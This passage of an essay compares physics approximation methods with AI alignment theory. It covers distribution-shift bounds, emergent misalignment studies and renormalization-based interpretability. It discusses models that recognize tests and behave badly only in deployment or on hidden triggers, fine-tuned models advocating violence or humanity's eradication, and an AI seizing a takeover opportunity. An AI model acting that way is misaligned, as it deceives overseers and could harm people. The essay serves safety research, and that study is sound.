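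A second example, originally from Ben-David and colleagues, shows that lowering λ can raise D. Training inputs and inputs in use alternate at equal intervals along a line. The right answer is no at every training point and yes at every point in use. If H contains only rules that answer yes below some threshold, D is tiny, because no such rule can separate points that alternate. But the threshold rule that is perfect in training answers no everywhere, so it is always wrong in use, and λ is nearly 1. A richer class that included a rule alternating between yes and no would bring λ down to zero. But that class could also tell the training points from the others, which would raise D/2 to 1, so the bound is uninformative with either class.

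Ben-David and colleagues also proved that both terms are necessary. Suppose the right answer to an input never changes between training and use, and either D or λ, but not both, is as small as we like. For most classes H, there are still problems on which every learning method has at least an even chance of being wrong half the time or more. Adding training examples or unlabelled inputs from use doesn't help.

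Zhao gives a simpler impossibility result for inputs that never occur in training. Suppose such inputs make up a fraction q of those in use, and imagine two worlds where the right answers are opposite for these inputs and the same for all others. The training data are identical in both worlds, so a method that learns only from those data produces the same rule in both. That rule is wrong on each new input in exactly one of the worlds. Its errors on new inputs, as a fraction of all inputs in use, therefore sum to q across the two worlds, so the fraction is at least q/2 in one of them.

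A real opportunity for a system to take over its developer's computers is an input of this kind, since no sensible developer would offer one in training. The result doesn't imply that the system will misuse the opportunity, because systems often generalize well to new situations. But no amount of training data can guarantee that it will behave well in that situation without an assumption about how behaviour in training carries over to new inputs.

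### Systems that recognize tests

Suppose the developer's tests take the place of the training distribution, and H contains one rule that always behaves well and another that behaves well on tests and badly in use. The two rules never disagree on tests and always disagree in use, so D reaches its maximum of 2. D/2 is then 1, and the bound allows the system to be wrong every time.

This requires only that some rule in H can recognize the tests by any clue, such as overly generic names or overly tidy files on a simulated computer. D depends on what rules in H can distinguish, even if people can't tell the two sets of inputs apart.

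The bound is then uninformative about every system in the class, including those that would never act on the clue. In 2019, Seiichi Kuroki and colleagues proposed a refinement that holds one of the two rules fixed at the best rule for training and varies only the other. It doesn't help here, because the second rule can still match the first on every test and contradict it in use. To rule out such a contradiction, developers need evidence about which rule training selected, and the system's answers on tests can't provide it.

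D cannot shrink as H gets richer, because it is a maximum over pairs of rules in H. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two mixed samples that a linear classifier can't separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the samples are close for linear rules and far apart for nonlinear ones. More capable models can presumably compute more distinctions, so the distance between tests and real use should grow with capability unless tests become more realistic at the same rate.

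Language models sometimes remark that they seem to be in a test. More worryingly, a model can behave differently in tests and in use without any such remark. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which attempts to repair misaligned models only hid the problem. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain contextual triggers. This does not show that the models recognized that they were being tested, but behavior that depends on a trigger missing from the tests has the same effect on the bound.

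Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, which may bring D close to zero for everyday behaviour. Doing the same for catastrophic behaviour is much harder, because a fully realistic test of whether a system would misuse a power station's controls would require giving the system real control of the station.

When the difference is detectable, overseers can also use a separate detector to flag unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person or a safer system. Zhao notes that the simplest detectors rely on a network's own confidence, which can be high even on inputs unlike anything in training. A detector that flags everything new is safe but makes the system useless for new work. Some recent learning methods have a similar safeguard. They examine unlabelled inputs from use, then either return a rule with a guaranteed low error or decline to return one.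 If the class of rules can recognize the tests, a method that compares training inputs with inputs from use should always decline.

### Equal scores, different generalization

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ambiguity is a general feature of neural networks. Many different settings of the weights can have the same training loss, and some solve the task in different ways. Two such networks can perform identically on every available test and still behave differently in new situations. The paper concludes that developers need to understand the structure a network has learned as well as its scores.

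It also describes how learning might come to prefer the wrong solution. The argument uses Bayesian learning, which considers all possible settings of the weights and gives each a probability based on how well it fits n examples. Under some technical conditions, the total probability of a solution and its near neighbours is roughly proportional to

exp(−nℓ − c log n),

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and c measures its complexity. A solution has a low c if its weights can vary a lot with little effect on the loss.

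Suppose the intended solution's loss is 0.001 nats lower than that of a simpler, misaligned solution, but its complexity is 50 higher. Bayesian learning favours the misaligned solution until the number of training samples, n, reaches about 670,000, when the difference in loss begins to outweigh the difference in complexity. If the two losses are exactly equal, Bayesian learning always favours the simpler solution, and the odds in its favour grow as n⁵⁰. In that case, more data of the same kind makes the problem worse, and the remedy is to collect data on which the two solutions behave differently.

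This formula is an expansion with 1/n as its small parameter. The neglected terms in the exponent grow only as log log n, so the approximation is good for large n. But using it to check for misalignment requires ℓ and c for both solutions, and nobody can calculate c for an aligned solution that hasn't been found. Ordinary training is also not Bayesian, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which the theory was a useful guide. The theory implies only that training could prefer misaligned solutions if they are simpler than aligned ones, not that they are simpler.

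### Emergent misalignment

A model's training can change as well as its inputs. Developers usually make small changes by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on new examples. If a small amount of fine-tuning always had a correspondingly small effect on unrelated behaviour, developers could treat the fine-tuned model as a perturbation of the one they had already tested.

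In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on examples of insecure code. According to Domingues and colleagues, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, with many models and many kinds of training data, including some that look harmless.

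In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They trained each copy for one pass over roughly 5,400 to 6,400 examples, adjusting only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They then asked 168 questions from outside the training domains, eight times each. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

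| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers (out of 1,344) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 360 | 26.8% |
| Financial | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3% |

The three models' misalignment seems to come partly from the same components. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between words, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. These figures come from only nine questions. The rates before the intervention were also well above those for the full set of 168, so the choice of questions evidently affects the results a great deal.

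### Doubts about measurement

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a small set of questions and report a single rate. That rate depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and it can include mistakes the model makes because fine-tuning damaged its abilities. Domingues and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and excluded test items from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned the models on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no misalignment.

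The effect varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also lost almost 7 percentage points on capability tests. Qwen's near-zero shift may be an artefact of the method, because Qwen has an unusual architecture and the adapter left most of its information-mixing layers unchanged. Shifts showed no clear relation to model size. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

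A single rate predicted the overall size of the shift fairly well but poorly predicted which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced a rate of zero on the original questions but increased discrimination by 0.18.

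Superficial features of the training data also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the data while keeping the same content, for example from requests for advice to coding tasks, significantly reduced misalignment. It also questions whether misaligned models share a common mechanism. Removing a model's own "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity, made it less misaligned, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code made it more misaligned. This finding may be compatible with Haseeb and Tahir's result, since all three of their datasets consisted of bad advice.

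Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that response length can be just as misleading. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

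These results leave little doubt that narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly, but the size of the change is very hard to predict. Two training sets that people would consider equivalent can have very different effects, so a developer can't judge from reading the data how small a change to training is.

### A jump or a steep curve

Some researchers describe the onset of emergent misalignment as a phase transition. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues trained the simplest possible adapter, which can add only a single direction to a model's internal activity, and reported a sharp phase transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. At a given training step, their measure compares the direction to the adapter's weights five steps earlier with the direction to its weights five steps later. A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and a value near +1 means they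 have almost reversed direction. The same year, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch tracked changes in a model's answers during fine-tuning and found that behaviour changed later than the peak in the size of the training gradients would suggest.

Rao and colleagues repeated Turner's measurement. The measure spiked at about step 200 during the first round of risky advice but not in the later rounds, although the model's behaviour changed in those too. The spike is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is becoming misaligned.

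A model's answer probabilities cannot literally jump during training, because they vary continuously with its weights and each training step changes the weights only slightly. A magnet with finitely many atoms also changes smoothly, and its transition becomes perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size. Zhao therefore argues that anyone who claims a phase transition in a neural network should identify a quantity that tracks the underlying mechanism and show that its change becomes sharper as the model, the data or the amount of computation grows.

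Thresholds can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that the average alignment score of a model's answers falls steadily from 90 to 10 during training, with a standard deviation of 10, and that answers below 30 count as misaligned. Halfway through, when the average is 50, only 2% of answers count as misaligned, but the share rises to 84% by the time the average reaches 20.

Direct evidence also suggests that the onset of emergent misalignment is steep but smooth. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with how well models had learned their narrow training data. In most cases, each halving of the training loss added about the same amount of misalignment. They also varied the learning-rate schedule and found none that gave much better alignment at the same or a lower loss. A rapid fall in the loss can still make the onset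 look abrupt.

A steep curve can be almost as bad for prediction as a jump. In the earlier example with two modes of behaviour, the share of the bad mode was a smooth function of pressure, but its initial slope gave no useful warning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar delay when it fine-tuned large models on insecure code and tested them every five steps. On average, 93% of the learning on the coding task came before any emergent misalignment appeared, so a developer who extrapolated from that period would have expected none.

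The delay also gives developers a chance to stop training. In five of the seven runs in which misalignment emerged, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. In the other two, the last safe checkpoint kept 75% and 87% of it. But developers can find that checkpoint only if their tests detect the misalignment, and a misaligned model that behaves well on the tests would pass at every checkpoint.

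### Distribution shift against the five tests

At zero shift, the system's error rate in use is the one developers measured. This reference point is solved in a limited sense, since developers can know the error rate without understanding the system. The system is safe there only if the error rate is low, the graders could recognize bad answers, and the remaining errors are harmless. For fine-tuning, the reference point is the original model, which developers also know only through testing.

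Developers can estimate D from unlabelled inputs, but the estimate is likely to be too low because it relies on their own classifier, which may miss clues that the system can pick up. They can't estimate λ without correct answers for inputs from deployment. The amount of fine-tuning is easy to measure in steps or examples, but neither number captures the features of the data that determine the effect of fine-tuning.

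Ben-David's bound is a theorem that limits the error at any distance from the training distribution. If λ is small and known, the approximation is fully controlled near zero shift. For emergent misalignment there are only fitted curves, which differ between models and datasets.

A useful system can have a small D if it does routine work on familiar inputs. A spam filter that developers retrain every week on recent mail may qualify. General-purpose assistants and agents probably don't, because people value them for handling new tasks, and a classifier that is right 75% of the time is enough to make the bound useless. Fine-tuning is more promising, since a model can sometimes learn most of a narrow task before its other behaviour changes noticeably.

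D should grow as systems become more capable, because they can detect subtler differences between tests and real use, and because people will give them powers that no test can safely reproduce. The evidence on fine-tuning is more encouraging, since Domingues and colleagues found no sign that larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment.

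## What theorists can do when nothing is small

With a small parameter, theorists can know how large their error is, which effects matter most, and why they can trust a simplified model. The pendulum's expansion shows that a swing of 10 degrees lengthens the period by 0.19%, so a clockmaker who needs 0.01% accuracy has to include the first correction but can ignore the second. Without an expansion, the clockmaker would have to build the clock and time it to find the error.

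Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, often have no small parameter to control their approximations. Suppose an explanation of a network correctly predicts 95% of its outputs. The other 5% may be noise, or it may include everything a safety researcher cares about, and the explanation gives no way to tell which.

Physicists often have to work without a small parameter. Most of their methods have a counterpart in alignment, but the counterpart usually lacks what makes the physics version trustworthy.

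### Expanding in a number that isn't small

As a magnet cools towards the temperature T_c at which it magnetizes, it responds more and more strongly to an outside magnetic field. The response grows in proportion to (T − T_c)^(−γ). The exponent γ is hard to calculate because groups of atoms of every size fluctuate together. In a world with more than four dimensions these fluctuations would hardly matter, and γ would be exactly 1. In 1972 Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher therefore treated the number of dimensions as a continuous quantity, 4 − ε, and expanded in ε. For magnets whose atoms can point only up or down,

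γ = 1 + ε/6 + 25ε²/324 + ….

Real magnets have three dimensions, so ε is 1. The best current value of γ is 1.237.

| Order | Estimate of γ at ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.167 |
| 2 | 1.244 |
| 3 | 1.195 |
| 4 | 1.338 |
| 5 | 0.892 |

The second-order estimate is within 0.6% of the best value, but later estimates get worse. Physicists trust the early terms mainly because the resulting estimates agree with simulations and with measurements on magnets and fluids.

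The closest counterpart in alignment is the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues measured, which also works better than the size of its parameter, √KL, suggests. But Gao and colleagues had to fit their coefficients, whereas Wilson and Fisher calculated theirs from the solved case. Researchers have also checked γ in many independent ways, but the curve only against the gold reward model.

### Resummation

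Theorists use resummation to try to get a good estimate from coefficients whose plain sum is bad. One method replaces the polynomial with a ratio of two polynomials whose series expansion starts with the same coefficients. For the quartic integral, the ratio (1 + 14.5g)/(1 + 17.5g) reproduces 1 − 3g + 52.5g². At g = 0.1, where the true value is 0.858, the ratio gives 0.891, while the three terms add up to 1.225. With two more coefficients, the ratio method gives 0.869 and the plain sum is 7.94. Similar methods, combined with Borel summation, turn the erratic series for γ into an estimate of about 1.24.

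This works when the early coefficients reflect how the whole function behaves. They don't in the earlier example, where a rare mode B takes over at β = 20. A ratio of quadratics that matches mode B's share through fourth order gives a share of four in a billion at β = 20, where the true share is a half.

Expanding the log-odds of mode B works far better. If p is mode B's share of answers, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal β − 20 at every pressure, so the first-order expansion is exact. A developer who found mode B in one answer in a thousand at β = 13 could extend the straight line and predict the takeover at β = 20. In real training, the line would bend as the system discovered new exploits. The method also works only for behaviour that the developer has already noticed and can count.

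### Exact results

Some results hold however strong the interactions are. For example, the electron is the lightest particle with an electric charge, so conservation of charge forbids it from decaying into lighter particles.

Inequalities can be nearly as useful. In a helium atom, the repulsion between the two electrons is too strong to treat as a minor correction. Ignoring it gives an energy of −109 electronvolts (eV), while the measured value is −79.0 eV. But in quantum mechanics, any trial description of the electrons has an average energy at or above the true minimum. A simple trial description with one adjustable number gives −77.5 eV, so a theorist knows without an experiment that the true energy is no higher.

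Capping the density ratio gives a similar bound, because it limits harm whatever the proxy reward is. But unlike the helium bound, which needs only the equations of quantum mechanics, the cap is useful only if someone has measured how much harm the base policy does.

Alignment has no known counterpart to the conservation of charge. Neural networks have exact symmetries. For example, swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, leaves the outputs unchanged. But this symmetry concerns how a network stores a function and doesn't restrict which function it learns. The nearest thing to a conservation law is a restriction from outside the network. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, however strongly training has selected for doing so. Such a restriction is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and it also blocks legitimate uses of the account, such as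 paying bills.

### Simulation and extrapolation

Expansions in a small parameter mostly fail for the strong force at everyday energies, so physicists simulate it on a grid of points that represents space and time. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues used grids with three different spacings, all much smaller than a proton, and extrapolated to a spacing of zero. They also had to extrapolate from quarks heavier than real ones. They calculated a proton mass of 936 MeV (a unit of energy also used for mass), with an uncertainty of about 4%. The measured value is 938 MeV.

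Extrapolation depends on knowing how the error shrinks. A 6-sided polygon inside a circle gives 3 as an estimate of π, and a 12-sided one gives 3.1058. Geometry shows that the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of sides, and extrapolating on that basis gives 3.1411, which is about 70 times more accurate than the 12-sided estimate. Assuming that the error is inversely proportional to the number of sides itself would give 3.2117, which is worse than not extrapolating. In grid simulations of the strong force, nothing in the original problem is small, but the method introduces a small parameter, the grid spacing, and the theory of the strong force shows how the error depends on it.

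AI developers extrapolate too. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point to scaling laws (simple formulas for how performance improves with size, data and computation) and to methods for choosing a large model's training settings by experimenting on small ones. These work well for average performance. But a small language model does not approximate a large one as a coarse grid approximates a fine one, and no theory gives the form of the relationship between a model's size and its rate of deception. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and the effects of narrow fine-tuning.

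### Renormalization

Renormalization explains why most details of a system stop mattering at large scales. A simple case is a long chain of atoms that each point up or down, with k again standing for interaction strength divided by temperature. Averaging over every second atom leaves a chain with half as many atoms. It still has interactions only between neighbours, but their strength is now k′, where

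tanh k′ = (tanh k)².

Starting from k = 1, repeated averaging reduces k to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Atoms far enough apart have almost no effect on one another, so the chain doesn't magnetize. Every step is exact, and none requires k to be small.

In three dimensions the calculation is approximate. Close to T_c, each doubling of the scale multiplies the effect of a slight temperature difference by about 3.0 and that of an outside magnetic field by about 5.6. Physicists call quantities relevant if their effects grow in this way and irrelevant if they shrink. The details that distinguish one magnet from another are irrelevant, and the effect that shrinks most slowly is multiplied by about 0.56 at each doubling. After ten doublings the three factors are roughly 60,000, 30 million and 0.003. Materials with very different atoms therefore have the same γ, which physicists call universality. Fluids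 also have this γ at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable.

Renormalization ranks effects without starting from a small parameter, but one emerges during the analysis: the ratio of the spacing between atoms to the distances of interest. The irrelevant details are negligible because this ratio is tiny.

### Renormalizing a neural network

Researchers at the nonprofit Principles of Intelligence and several universities want to do something similar for AI. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes tools that would describe a network at an adjustable level of detail and limit how much the omitted details could matter. The researchers don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics.

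Coarse-graining means averaging over fine details. Their programme could apply it to a network's weights, internal activity, input text or training data. It distinguishes implicit renormalization, which a network carries out itself, from explicit renormalization, which researchers apply to a trained network.

Diffusion models, which generate images, are their clearest example of the implicit kind. Adding noise to a picture destroys its textures first and its overall composition last, and the model learns to reverse this step by step, so the noise level acts as a scale. Language models also seem to track variables that change slowly, such as the topic and the speaker, alongside fast ones such as grammar. But nobody trained them to arrange information by scale, and several candidate scales may conflict.

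The sparse autoencoder is an example of the explicit kind. It rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. When researchers lengthen the list, one "scientist" feature can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as finer resolution reveals new detail in a physical system.

A full method would take three inputs: a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and an observable (some measurable behaviour) with an acceptable error. It would return a shorter set of features, ranked by their effect on the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it had dropped. Greenspan and colleagues call the property behind this bound separation of scales. If z stands for the features that remain, w for the discarded ones and X for the observable, the strongest version would be

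|X(z, w) − X(z, w′)| ≤ error allowance, for every z, w and w′.

If X measured deception, for example, this would prove that the discarded details could not make the network much more deceptive than the coarse description implied. It would be a controlled approximation for the cases that worry alignment researchers. They expect to reach a weaker, probabilistic version first.

Even the weaker version will be hard to establish. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million and shifts the network's activity by 10 units along a direction that is otherwise inactive. The variance in that direction is 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001, compared with perhaps 1 in an ordinary direction. A tool that ranked directions by variance would discard this one, although it determines what the network does whenever the trigger appears. Greenspan and colleagues suggest checking a cutoff by disturbing the discarded directions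 and watching the observable. But if there are 10,000 such directions, a random disturbance of 10 units moves the activity by only about 0.1 units along any one of them, so the check could easily miss the trigger.

Physicists call a quantity dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect at large scales. Greenspan and colleagues include such features in their list of things that could make their programme fail.

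They also make two concessions that are central to the comparison. The first concerns locality. In most physical systems, parts interact mainly with their neighbours, which lets physicists bound the effect of small-scale fluctuations on large-scale behaviour. In a network, "nearby" could refer to adjacent words, related items in the data or similar patterns of activity. If researchers choose a definition that doesn't match how the network works, coarse-graining may produce a description that nobody can interpret. Without some form of locality, the obvious bounds are also useless. For instance, if each of 96 layers could double a disturbance, multiplying the layers' factors would only bound its growth at a factor of about 10²⁹.

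The second concession is that nobody knows which scale to use. Greenspan and colleagues say that width, learning rate and the amount of data influence what a network learns but are not scales along which to coarse-grain it. They expect the right scale, if there is one, to combine several quantities that researchers can now track. Even a coarse description of a network may need a great many features, and networks may not have the fixed points (descriptions that further coarse-graining leaves unchanged) that produce universality in physics.

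A commenter on *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post on the programme, asked whether these methods could find a tiger's cells and tissues from complete chemical data about it, or only its overall thermodynamics. The reply cited semiconductors, where physicists treat the nearest few impurities individually and the distant ones as random noise. Researchers might likewise describe a particular behaviour of a network with a few specific circuits plus a statistical background. This is a reasonable hope, but a semiconductor is a regular crystal with occasional impurities, and it isn't clear that a trained network has anything as regular as the crystal.

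For now the programme is mainly a plan. Its next steps are to build a toy model with a known hierarchy of features and a general tool for real networks. Nobody has yet proved separation of scales for a trained network of practical interest.

### Two theories for different regimes

Two theories of learning, both borrowed from statistical physics or closely related to it, might supply the missing description. One is singular learning theory, which gives the formula exp(−nℓ − c log n) used earlier to show how training could favour a simple, misaligned solution. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* presents the theory as an explanation of why neural networks generalize.

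The other method is mean-field theory. In the magnet equation m = tanh(km), each atom responds to the average magnetization, and the atoms' responses must average to that same value. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren apply this reasoning to neurons. They trained a wide two-layer network, then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each responding only to the combined output of the finished network. Together, the new neurons had the same distribution as the originals and a very similar loss. When the new neurons were given the wrong combined output, the distributions no longer matched.

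The theory's main success is with a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Dmitry and Lauren describe how Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel predicted the distribution of its neurons' weights and the share of the data at which it switches from memorizing answers to calculating them. This switch is a true phase transition. The theory uses a version of the infinite-width limit that, unlike the standard one, allows the network to learn features.

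Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author of the renormalization paper, argues that singular learning theory and mean-field theory describe different regimes. Singular learning theory keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of training examples, n, goes to infinity. In the worst case, its formula becomes accurate only when n is exponentially large in the number of weights, far more examples than any real network is trained on. Mean-field theory lets the number of neurons go to infinity instead. In the modular addition network, the leading term comes from many neurons whose weights follow a shared distribution, and it cannot be explained by a single solution and its neighbours.

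Vaintrob's second example is a network that learns to reproduce a matrix. The matrix's singular values are the strengths of its patterns. Singular learning theory works here if some singular values are clearly nonzero and the rest are practically zero. This means n must be far above 1/s² for each value s in the first group and far below it for each in the second. But the singular values in real networks tend to fall gradually. If the i-th value is i^(−0.4), for example, 1/s² is 6.3 for the tenth and 6.8 for the eleventh. No n is both far above 6.3 and far below 6.8, and the other neighboring values are also too close together to separate into two groups.

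This argument implies that the formula's small parameter, 1/n, may not be small enough to be useful, even for a network with a very large training set. Singular learning theory is still correct in the limit where 1/n goes to zero. Vaintrob also praises its proponents' experiments, whose measurements make sense as thermodynamics whether or not the formula holds.

Mean-field theory is limited too, since it works best for shallow networks and shallow mechanisms within deep ones. Dmitry and Lauren say it makes no sense to ask which regime a real model is in, because the regimes are strictly defined only at infinite width. Different mechanisms in a finite network may resemble different infinite-width limits. If so, no single expansion is likely to describe the whole network.

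### Turbulence

Physicists have had the equations of fluid flow since the 1840s, but turbulence is still hard to analyze with them because it contains eddies of many sizes that interact strongly. Low viscosity doesn't provide a useful small parameter, because setting the viscosity to zero is a singular perturbation.

In 1941 Andrey Kolmogorov made progress by assuming that, at intermediate scales, the statistics of a turbulent flow depend only on distance and on the rate at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones. This implies that the average of the p-th power of the difference in velocity between two points a distance r apart is proportional to r^(p/3). For p = 3, this result follows exactly from the equations of fluid flow. For p = 2, the predicted exponent is 0.67 and the measured one is about 0.70. For p = 10, the prediction is 3.3 and the measurement is about 2.6.

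If r shrinks by a factor of 1,000, these differences leave the average for p = 2 about a fifth below the prediction and the average for p = 10 more than a hundred times above it. High powers depend on rare, violent events, so the theory describes typical fluctuations well but extreme ones badly.

A theory of deep learning could easily have the same weakness. Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because researchers know the equations that govern training and can record every weight at every step. In their view, that leaves complexity as the main obstacle. Turbulence shows how serious that obstacle can be even when the equations are known. Aircraft designers manage with approximate models, wind tunnels and safety margins, but they can test a wing beyond the loads it will meet in service. Developers can't safely test an AI system by giving it more opportunity to cause a catastrophe than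 it will have in deployment.

### Theorems, physics and experiments

Researchers disagree about what kind of theory to aim for. Simon and colleagues expect a "learning mechanics" that predicts average behaviour accurately, without requiring rigorous worst-case bounds. They want it to start from first principles, make experimentally testable predictions, and specify where it stops working. They hope it will eventually give AI safety a firm foundation, partly by supporting interpretability, which they compare to biology. Some sceptics are becoming more favourable to this kind of work. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* reports finding parts of the work on infinite width and depth "much more interesting than I thought" after rereading the literature. Still, a theory could predict average behaviour accurately and leave rare failures unexplained.

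Other theorists want theorems with explicit assumptions, because a theorem covers untried cases as long as its assumptions hold. They accept that the assumptions will be somewhat wrong, so they propose to keep them few and simple, test each one separately, and calculate how much a given violation would change the conclusion. The size of the violation would then be a small parameter.

A third group replies that everything then depends on the assumptions. They argue that in a complicated environment, theorists can either prove nothing or prove something from assumptions that fail in practice. In a favourite example, a designer proves that a bridge can bear any force up to some limit, but the bridge collapses because a weaker force pushes it in time with its natural swing.

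Suppose the bridge behaves like a spring with 1% of critical damping. A push at the limit that reverses in time with the swing can bend it about 64 times as far as a steady push of the same strength. The assumption about the force was true, and a correct theorem based on it would have given the factor of 64, but the designer left motion out of the model. Defenders of theorems can say that better mathematics would have revealed the problem, since resonance appears in the simplest model of anything that swings. Critics can say that a designer who had never seen resonance might not have thought to include motion.

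The same dispute arises over training. A proof might treat training as a smooth path, while real training takes finite steps with rounded numbers and could diverge from that path at a critical point. Critics conclude that experiments must guide the work, and that developers should avoid any situation in which a theory has to work the first time.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that once an AI system is able to seize power, it is in a situation that no test has reproduced, so any claim that it will behave as it did in the laboratory depends on a theory of how it thinks. The post doubts such theories too, and gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which passed countless tests but would have failed for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

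The small parameter in that example is v²/c², where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. It is about 0.00000003 for the planet Mercury, whose orbit differs very slightly from Newton's predictions. At half the speed of light it is 0.25, and Newton's formula underestimates the energy needed to reach that speed by about a fifth. Working this out in advance requires relativity, because nothing in Newtonian mechanics gives the speed of light a special role. A theory of AI could likewise pass every available test while depending on the smallness of a quantity that nobody has thought to measure.
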